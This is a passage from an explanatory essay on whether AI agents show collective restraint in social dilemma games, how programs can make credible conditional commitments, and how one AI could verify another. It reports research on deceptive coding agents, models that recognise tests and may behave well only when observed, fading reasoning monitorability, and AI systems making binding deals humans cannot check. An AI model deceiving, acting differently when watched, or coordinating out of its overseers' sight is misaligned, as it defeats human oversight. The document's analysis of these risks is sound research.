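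Selfishness alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely self-interested players would preserve the reserve if each valued the next round's electricity at 95% of this round's. At 90%, they would drain it slightly more than any of the models did. Electricity ten rounds away is worth 60% of today's at the first rate and 35% at the second. The models therefore behaved like impatient players. The experiment cannot show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate, but the GovSim results suggest that a chance to talk might have helped. The experiment also had no human players, so people might have done no better.

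### A fair share whatever the risk

Other models hold back even when they have no reason to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games of the collective-risk dilemma from the first delegation experiment, in which six players start with 40 units each and try to reach a shared target of 120. This time they varied *p*, the risk that players lose everything if the group misses the target, from 0 to 100%.

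A player who pays an equal share of the target gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*) units, where *p* is the risk of losing everything. The two amounts are equal when *p* is 50%, so a group that wants the most money should pay nothing when the risk is lower and exactly 120 units when it is higher.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and their contributions could achieve nothing. Human groups in the original experiment, however, responded strongly to risk, reaching the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

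Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 reached the target more reliably than groups of people, succeeding in at least 98% of games with all levels of risk counted together. But Grok's players usually kept contributing long after the target was safe, and gave away most of their money. Qwen3-235B's players contributed too little. They typically paid 2 units each per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, a total of 108 units for the group, and missed the target in 98% of games.

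Some models could identify the incentives but did not act on them. When the researchers asked in separate calls whether paying or keeping would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk. Yet they paid almost the same amount at low risk as at high risk. Extreme caution might explain paying to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything, but it cannot explain paying at zero risk, so the models seem to pay a fair share out of habit.

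This habit could help collective restraint. Disagreement about danger can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and agents that hold back regardless of the risk would avoid that problem. But they would also give something up where restraint protects nobody. And when everyone else does exactly their share, one member who does less makes the group miss its target. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

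### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason at length before answering were less cooperative. Both used the public goods game, in which players can pay into a pot that grows and is then split equally. Players can free-ride by taking a share without paying in.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them all or contribute them all. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the players, so each contributed point returns only half a point to its giver. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does. When the game was played once, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 20%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash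 contributed in every trial, but its reasoning version did so in only 2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell only slightly with reasoning, from 99% to 93%.

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so a test on GPT-4o alone is better evidence of the effect of reasoning. When GPT-4o had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. In one trial with five steps, the model's last step was to ensure self-interest, a goal the prompt had not mentioned.

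Reasoning models can also change how their partners play. In ten-round games with two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, the GPT-4o players began by contributing 95% of the time but did so less often as the game went on. The o1 players contributed somewhat more often over time, but the group's contribution rate ended below 50%. In these groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, although groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

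Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in games with seven agents and 15 rounds. The reasoning model o1-mini gave an average of 5.4 out of 20 tokens a round, while Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, gave 18.7. People gave 18.3 in the earlier experiment that the game was based on. Players could choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another, so these figures do not measure purely voluntary restraint.

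Even in that study, more reasoning sometimes led to more giving. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. In the energy game, Gemini's reserve averaged 46% below the level at which it refills fastest, and higher reasoning effort cut this gap to 10%. It made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. The CoopEval benchmark, however, found that recent models tend to defect in one-shot games.

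A likely explanation is that reasoning helps an agent see what its goal requires. A player who wants the most points should free-ride in a single public goods game, but if it will fish the same lake again next month, careful reasoning also shows that overfishing now will leave fewer fish to catch later. DeepSeek-V3's behavior fits this explanation. It cooperated in only 3% of Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas but showed almost perfect restraint in the fishing game, where it could also talk to the other players. Free-riding in a one-shot game is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat a resource it expects to keep using.

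### Instructions, framing and training

If reasoning serves a goal, the goal given in the prompt should strongly affect what players do. Huynh and colleagues tested this by rewriting their prompt in neutral language and then adding that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average amount players paid out of their 40 units.

| Model | No goal stated, 0% risk | Own payoff only, 0% risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
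|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When told to be selfish, Claude and Gemini nearly stopped giving pointlessly, but they still paid their share at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk, as a player interested only in money should. Grok hardly responded. Telling a model to be selfish therefore does not always make it free-ride, and can make its restraint more sensible.

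Stronger instructions have stronger effects. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write computer programs that would play repeated games using either "collective" or "exploitative" strategies, without defining either word. In a public goods game, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies defected throughout and earned the minimum payoff. In a common-pool game, Haiku was the only model whose collective strategies earned the maximum payoff at every group size. Much of a model's restraint may depend on what its principal asks for.

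The story around a game can matter as much as the goal. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics the same but replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish builds up and residents must spend time removing it. Of the eight models that had emptied the lake within about two months, five kept the house habitable for the full year in every run. The agents often discussed taking turns, which they had not done when fishing. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from human text that people take turns doing chores. Smaller changes in wording matter less. When Huynh and colleagues removed phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster" from their prompt, most models paid about as much as before.

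Training probably explains some of the differences between models, but the evidence is indirect. Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because companies train them on human feedback, which rewards considerate behaviour, and that reasoning models may have inherited a competitive tendency from techniques first developed for poker programs, since in poker one player's gain is another's loss. Both explanations are guesses, because neither they nor the other researchers compared the same model before and after a particular stage of training.

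DeepSeek R1's results show how hard it is to assign a model a fixed disposition. R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's one-shot game. In the repeated public goods game of Willis and colleagues, it was the most robust of the six models, and its groups did well even with exploitative strategies. But its strategies changed more than any other model's when the researchers reworded the prompt.

### Larger groups and competition

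Most of these experiments had four to seven players. Willis and colleagues could test groups of up to 256 because each model wrote its strategies in advance instead of choosing each move. In their public goods game, the pot is doubled and split equally, so a player who contributes 1 unit in a group of *n* gets back 2/*n* units. That is half a unit in a group of 4, but less than a hundredth of a unit in a group of 256. Free-riding becomes more tempting as the group grows, even though everyone still ends up with twice as much if all contribute as if none do.

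Larger groups also make coordination harder. In the common-pool game, where the resource is ruined if everybody defects in a single round, every model did worse as groups grew. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in a collective-risk game with 16 or more players. Some of its strategies relied on players taking turns on a schedule, which the prompt had ruled out, and defected to punish players who missed their turn.

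Willis and colleagues next simulated competition among 512 users, who began evenly divided among the models and the two attitudes. Less successful users tended to copy more successful ones. When agents played in groups of 64, exploitative strategies won in all 100 simulations of each of the three games. In groups of four, collective strategies won in every simulation of the common-pool game, but exploitative ones still won in the other two. In the common-pool game, users got 73% of the possible gain from cooperation in groups of four and only 5% in groups of 64.

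Small groups helped because some happened to contain only cooperators, and these earned so much that other users copied them. Huynh and colleagues found something similar in their simulation of competition. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At 90% risk, groups formed by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. When 30 agents met in random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share.

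Competition thus seems to harm restraint less when there are many small groups and the successful ones spread. But the leading AI developers all compete in one group, so a developer that holds back is compared with the rivals that benefit from its restraint, much like a player in the single group of six.

### Games without real stakes

In these games, a model loses nothing when a simulated lake runs dry. The prompt gives it a role and sometimes a goal, and its moves show how it plays that role. Salib's argument concerns AIs with goals of their own that a dangerous successor would frustrate, and none of these games puts such a goal at risk. The games are more informative about agents that act for a principal, because those agents also get their goals from someone else. Even these agents might behave differently when their moves cost a real customer money.

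The games also leave out much of what makes restraint difficult. Players usually know the rules and start as equals, and the effects of overuse follow a fixed formula. AI developers disagree about how large the danger is and cannot easily see what their rivals are doing. A fisher who takes too much can cut back the next month, but a developer that breaks an agreement might gain a lasting lead.

Models have probably also read about these games. Li and Shirado did not tell their models how many rounds there would be, partly because the models might have learned from published research that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. A model could therefore recognise a public goods game and give the answer presented as right in its training text, but miss the same problem in ordinary work. The studies from 2026 also mostly used the cheaper models that companies might run in large numbers. Stronger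 models may plan better, which would help where restraint fails because models miscalculate, but not where a model really does gain by defecting.

The Centre for Human Progress plans to test agents in more lifelike simulations. Some real cases are also easy to observe. Willis and colleagues give the example of AI assistants that share an online service with a limit on requests, where each assistant can serve its own user faster by slowing down service for the other users. Records from such a service would show whether agents hold back when doing so delays work that someone is waiting for.

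## Commitment: binding oneself in advance

An agent that shows restraint in one game may defect in the next, and in a prisoner's dilemma it always has a reason to defect. Agents that want to rely on each other's restraint therefore need commitments. AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't, because one program can read another's code.

### From promises to conditional commitments

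A promise is a statement about what the speaker will do. To make a commitment, the speaker also changes its situation so that it will do what it said. A fisher who says she will stay ashore in March has only made a promise. If she then lends her boat to a cousin in another port for the month, she has committed herself. Her commitment is credible if the other fishers have good reason to believe it will hold, for instance because they watched the boat leave.

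A commitment can be real without being credible. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, mentions systems that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War to launch a nuclear counterattack with very little human involvement. Such a system deters only enemies who know about it, but the Soviet Union told outsiders little.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate, even a credible one, gives the other player no reason to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, the other player gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. A conditional commitment, which binds an actor only if others do the same or are bound to, can remove this incentive to defect. If the first player is bound to cooperate when the second does and to defect otherwise, the second gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In a stag hunt, an unconditional commitment is enough,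 because cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

Conditional commitments are harder to make when both players act at once. Neither can wait to see what the other does, so each has to bind itself to cooperate if the other is bound in the same way. These two commitments refer to each other, and it isn't obvious that they require either player to cooperate.

### How states bind themselves

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that actors may need to be able to bind themselves before they can restrain an opponent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to a scenario in which the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. A rival that fears for its survival might start a war to prevent this, so the United States would benefit from a credible commitment not to use the AI to overwhelm its rivals.

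States often make commitments credible by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Loss of reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in another country |
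| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some or all of it | Assets in escrow, returned if it keeps its word |

Sunk and instalment costs can show that a state is serious about a threat, but they are poor evidence of restraint. Suppose a peaceful state gains 10 from avoiding a war, while an aggressive state gains the same 10 plus perhaps 50 from dominating its rivals afterwards. The aggressive state will accept any loss that the peaceful state would, so a rival that sees a state accept such a loss learns nothing about which kind of state it is.

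Tying hands and escrow are better suited to restraint, because they penalize a state only if it breaks its word. But the penalty has to exceed what the state could gain by doing so, and overwhelming power could be worth more than any deposit. A dominant state might also care little about its reputation abroad, and its own voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. A state's intentions can also change, since new governments take over and power may alter the people who hold it.

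A state could instead give up the option of attacking, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it might build only AI systems that lack the relevant abilities or that refuse to help. But nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably, and harmless-looking research can lead to weapons. An AI that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a successor that doesn't. To prevent this, each system would have to refuse to build any successor without the same guarantee, but this would also preserve any mistake in the original rules.

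Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are uncertain. A government that doubts whether such dominance is possible, or whether the United States wants it, needs less reassurance, and several imperfect measures together might be enough.

Human commitments are weak partly because nobody can inspect a government's intentions or keep them from changing. Computer systems could be much better than humans at making their internal workings understandable and at making sophisticated conditional commitments, according to *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

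### Programs that match copies

Game theorists study this possibility using games in which each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the others before acting. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term and showed that cooperation can be a program equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

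The program that achieves this cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a program with different text, the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This gives the circular commitment a definite meaning. Each program can check whether the other player has made the same commitment by comparing the two files, so neither has to predict anything. Others had found this solution before Tennenholtz. LaVictoire et al. (2014) call the program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the "clique" of agents identical to itself.

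CliqueBot is fragile, however, because adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). Two companies that both wanted restraint would have to agree on every character of the program in advance.

### Programs that look for a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches all proofs up to a certain length and defects if none shows that the other program will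 cooperate.

DupocBot defects against a program that always defects because, as long as its proof system proves only true statements, it cannot find a proof that the program will cooperate. The outcome is harder to predict when two DupocBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect this circularity to prevent both from finding a proof and lead them to defect.

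In fact both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem concerns any statement for which a proof system can show "if this statement is provable, then it is true". In that case, the system can prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the derivation for two FairBots in symbols. In plain words, the reasoning is:

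1. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard way to construct sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose that S is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it is also provable that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is what S says, so we have just proved S.
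5. Since S is provable, both programs cooperate.

Step 3 assumes that the programs search long enough to find the proof. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which shows that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

No program can exploit DupocBot. A program that defects against it gets at most 1, and one that cooperates in a way DupocBot can verify gets 2, so two DupocBots are in equilibrium. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a seemingly nicer program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. They conjecture that this program would cooperate with DupocBot but DupocBot would defect, so willingness to cooperate may not be enough if the other side can't confirm it.

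### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability *e* without simulating the other. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what it does.

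When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability *e* of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore ends eventually, after an average of (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations, or 19 if *e* is 5%. Every level above copies the last one, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

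A program that always defects gets 3 with probability *e* and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*. Always cooperating would earn it 2, which is more as long as *e* is below 1/2. Defecting only some of the time is also worse than always cooperating, because a program that cooperates with probability *q* earns 1 + 2*e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*), which rises with *q* under the same condition.

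The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column when *e* is 5%.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | DupocBot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulator | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that DupocBot and the simulator cooperate with each other. The simulator copies whatever DupocBot does, so the circular proof still works. Rivals' engineers could therefore write different programs without consulting each other, and the programs could still cooperate on restraint.

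Both programs also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although they could get 3 by defecting. This lets unconditional cooperators survive, and defectors do well against them. Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026).

### A pact of many

AI development has more than two participants, and the employees who called for pacing it wrote that no company could easily slow down alone. A conditional commitment could help, because each company would have to slow down only if all the others were bound to do the same. If one refused, the others would not have to slow down, so their commitments would not make them fall behind.

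Tennenholtz extended his program to any number of players. If all the programs match, each plays its part in an agreed plan. If one player submits a different program, the other programs all switch to whatever most limits that player's payoff.

In the earlier public goods game with a doubled pot, if ten players each have 1 unit, each unit paid in returns only 0.2 to the payer, so free-riding is tempting. If every player submits a program that pays only if all ten programs match, each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because nobody else pays. The same is true with a thousand players, so this pact removes the temptation at any group size. In the experiments by Willis and colleagues, by contrast, restraint broke down as groups grew.

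However, a single holdout leaves everyone with 1. The players could instead agree to a smaller pact, whose members contribute only if at least six players join. With exactly six members, each member gets 1.2 and each of the four outsiders gets 2.2. No member gains by leaving, since the pact would collapse and everyone would get 1, and no outsider gains by joining. The smaller pact can work despite holdouts, but because they get more than members, every player would like to be the first to refuse, which can lead to a commitment race.

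Simulation is also difficult with more than two players. With three, each program simulates two others, each of which simulates two more. If *e* is 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, which makes more than 600 at the tenth level, and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, extends the method to larger groups. But unless the programs share a source of random numbers, the extended method can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

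### What language models do with open code

Until recently, programs were poor at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which each entry received its opponent's source code. The top three entries ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name with a meaningless string. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

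An accuracy of 88% is impressive but may be too low for a high-stakes conditional commitment. The programs also came from a public library, so the models may have seen many of them in training, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played a ten-round game and could read its opponent's code while playing. Between games, the agents saw the previous code and results and wrote new programs, ten times in all. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

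The agents reacted to each other but soon stopped relying on reading each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple versions of tit for tat, which need only the record of previous moves. Both there and in a more complicated game about collecting coins, programs read the opponent's code most the first time the agents played and much less afterwards. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

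Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. One planned to hide its real method, which predicted the opponent's next move, behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, but the program it submitted had no decoy. In a simulation of competition among the three types, either cooperative or deceptive agents could become a stable majority in the prisoner's dilemma, while the plain score-maximisers always took over in the coin game.

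Another experiment came closer to Tennenholtz's idea. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. It wrote each program separately, so it could not arrange for their text to match. Over ten matches of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated in 305 of the next 306 moves.

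This suggests that models can avoid CliqueBot's fragility, but the evidence is limited. The prompt recommended cooperating at first and using tit for tat when in doubt, which could produce the same result without any code-reading. The games were also all repeated, so players could punish defection in later rounds. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma would better test whether open code makes commitments credible.

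Glass tested one-off encounters using strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. The dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's written strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the dictator's required. Each of the nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, as both dictator and recipient.

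Mirror, which shares only with recipients that would share with it, won with a score of 59.1, compared with 48.1 for a strategy that always shared and 40.4 for one that always took. Two other models agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the result depends little on the judge, but it does depend on the payoffs. Glass assumed that money has diminishing value, so the recipient of a share gained about five times as much value as the giver lost. Always taking wins if half the money is worth less than half as much as all of it.

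When two Mirrors meet, their rule is consistent with both sharing and taking. For DupocBot, Löb's theorem resolves such cases in favour of cooperation. Here Claude chose sharing because it read Mirror as a friendly strategy, but a less generous reader could have chosen taking.

Conditional strategies can also punish each other over how they treat a third party. One strategy in the tournament took from anyone who gave to exploiters, including unconditional sharers. Another protected those sharers by taking from anyone who would take from them. Both rewarded cooperation and punished selfishness, yet they took from each other. AI systems with slightly different ideas of fair restraint could end up punishing each other in the same way, even if each could read the other's strategy perfectly.

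### Many possible agreements

Open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by changing alone, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could secure against hostile opponents.

This includes unequal deals. Suppose one player's program always cooperates and the other's defects 40% of the time, and each does this only if the other player submits the agreed program. The first player averages a payoff of 1.2 and the second 2.4. Both might accept the deal, because both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. Two AI companies could likewise find many binding agreements to slow down, each favouring one company over the other, and fail to settle on any.

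Even so, conditional programs make it much safer to try to cooperate. DupocBot gets 1 against a defector, the same as another defector would get, and 2 against another DupocBot. A player does worse with DupocBot than with constant defection only if the opponent would have cooperated with a defector. In an ordinary stag hunt, a hunter who trusts the wrong partner goes hungry, but a player who chooses DupocBot loses nothing if the opponent is unwilling to cooperate.

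### Neural networks are not short programs

The models companies build today are neural networks, which neither people nor other models can read as they could a short program like DupocBot. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which is why they prefer simulation. But simulation works only if the simulated program behaves exactly as the real one will. A model that could tell that it was being simulated might cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality.

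Leskelä doubts that AI systems will automatically be better than humans at commitment. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them for social life, while separately trained AI systems may be very different from one another. AI systems might therefore find it harder to understand each other than humans do. Greater intelligence may not solve this, since human researchers still don't fully understand the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons.

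An AI could instead write a small, readable program and let it act, as the models did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study. This works if the program controls everything that matters, such as the release of a payment. Restraint in AI development is harder to automate this way, because a short program might switch off one data centre while the AI that wrote it could still help train a model in another. Leskelä argues more generally that automatic devices don't stop an intelligent agent from arranging its surroundings so that it can defect anyway.

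Leskelä also argues that opacity hinders threats more than cooperation. If checking a commitment takes effort from both sides, a potential partner has a reason to help, while the target of a threat can refuse to take part. Simple devices, such as a bomb on a timer, are an exception because anyone can understand them.

### Who is bound?

Program equilibrium assumes that the program a player submits is the one that acts, but a company can change its AI after others have inspected it. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A company could also replace the model with an older version or a successor. An AI's commitment to restraint therefore has little value to others unless it also binds the company.

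In the collective-risk experiments, delegation could work as a commitment because participants could not intervene during the game, whereas an AI company can intervene whenever it likes.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) consider cryptography as a way to make AI commitments credible. Most of them work in the blockchain industry, where programs already enforce commitments involving large sums of money. An AI could supply a mathematical proof that it is running the parameters it has disclosed. In 2023, such proofs were feasible for networks the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. The alternative is to watch for violations and punish them, which takes less computation but fails when the gain from a single violation exceeds the penalty. A developer that reached superintelligence first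 by breaking a pact might gain more than any penalty could take away.

A cryptographic proof can show which network is running, but not what that network will do or whether its owner has another one elsewhere.

### Would an AI keep its word?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humans should not make deals with an AI that may become superintelligent. They imagine an AI that offers people a share of the future if they let it grow, and they expect it to break the deal. People keep promises partly because evolution gave them a sense of honour, which an AI would probably lack, and nobody could punish the AI once it was superintelligent.

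An AI might still be able to bind itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't tell whether it had. They compare humanity to the buyer of a used car that costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. If salesmen can recognise buyers who know nothing about cars, they will offer those buyers the broken ones. Even an honest AI would lose its deal, because people couldn't distinguish it from a dishonest one.

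An AI may also make a sincere promise and be wrong about what it will do later. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a weaker AI can't necessarily bind the smarter system it becomes. They cautiously compare this to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at age four.

These arguments weaken commitments between AI systems less. DupocBot keeps to its rule because its code contains nothing else, so it needs no sense of honour or fear of punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that two superintelligences could make binding deals by inspecting each other's minds. If they are right, AI systems could restrain themselves collectively under agreements that humans could neither join nor check.

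Their confidence about superintelligences goes well beyond the proofs, which cover programs only a few lines long. Two very capable systems would also be good at deceiving each other. Leskelä suggests that advanced AI systems might start out opaque and later redesign themselves to be readable, because others would then trust them enough to offer better deals. But if Salib's argument is right, the redesign would be risky for the AI, since the readable version might not share its goals. So an AI might have to solve its own alignment problem before it could make a credible commitment.

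## Verification: what one AI can know about another

A commitment changes a partner's behaviour only if the partner can check it. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AI systems will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people do. A more sceptical post, *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans.

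Suppose an AI agent promises not to help train a successor. Its partner would want to know what the agent would do if tempted to break the promise (its disposition), whether it has been replaced or altered since making the promise (its identity), and whether it or its owner is doing any forbidden training (their conduct). An AI might be easier to check than a person in one of these respects and harder in another.

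### Disposition: what would it do?

People judge what someone would do from that person's past, from what others report and from conversation, but they can't reset the person and test them again. Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, can test the model on thousands of invented temptations, reset it after each one and record every step of the computation. The weights specify the whole network exactly, whereas an MRI scan gives only a blurred picture of a brain.

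A model's weights determine how it will respond to any input, but even someone who has all of them can't tell by reading them how the model will respond to an input nobody has tried. Interpretability research aims to close this gap by working out what the numbers inside a network represent.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as its members explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still look inside models, but a full account of what a model would do is not close.

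Meanwhile, reading a model's outputs is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

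*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of the model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the activity, a long list of numbers, into a short text. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone, which it can do only if the text carries the right information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. This matters to a partner in an agreement because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during tests.

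The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so a fluent text could still mislead. The method also starts from copies of the model being studied, and a rival company would be reluctant to hand those over.

Even good interpretability tools may be better at showing that an AI is misaligned than at showing that it is trustworthy. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Evidence of trustworthiness matters more for a pact, because each AI needs to know that its partner would not defect in any situation likely to arise. One inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence of that.

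### Identity: is it the same system?

A person who makes a promise is still there to keep it next week, but an AI model is a file that its owner can replace in moments. Computers can, however, identify a file far more precisely than anyone can identify a person. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Two parties can therefore specify a model by agreeing on its hash. It is harder to show that the model with that hash is the one answering.

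Hardware attestation verifies which model is loaded in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The enclave computes the model's hash and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. A partner elsewhere can check the signature before sending anything confidential. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a test in which this protection slowed NVIDIA's Hopper chips by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for large models.

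An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets from an enclave by watching how it uses memory or how long its operations take. The partner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is difficult if the manufacturer is in a rival country.

A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, avoids the need for a trusted chip. A company could publish the hash of its secret weights and attach to each answer a proof that the model with that hash produced it. The drawback, as Sun and colleagues pointed out, is that this takes a lot of extra computation.

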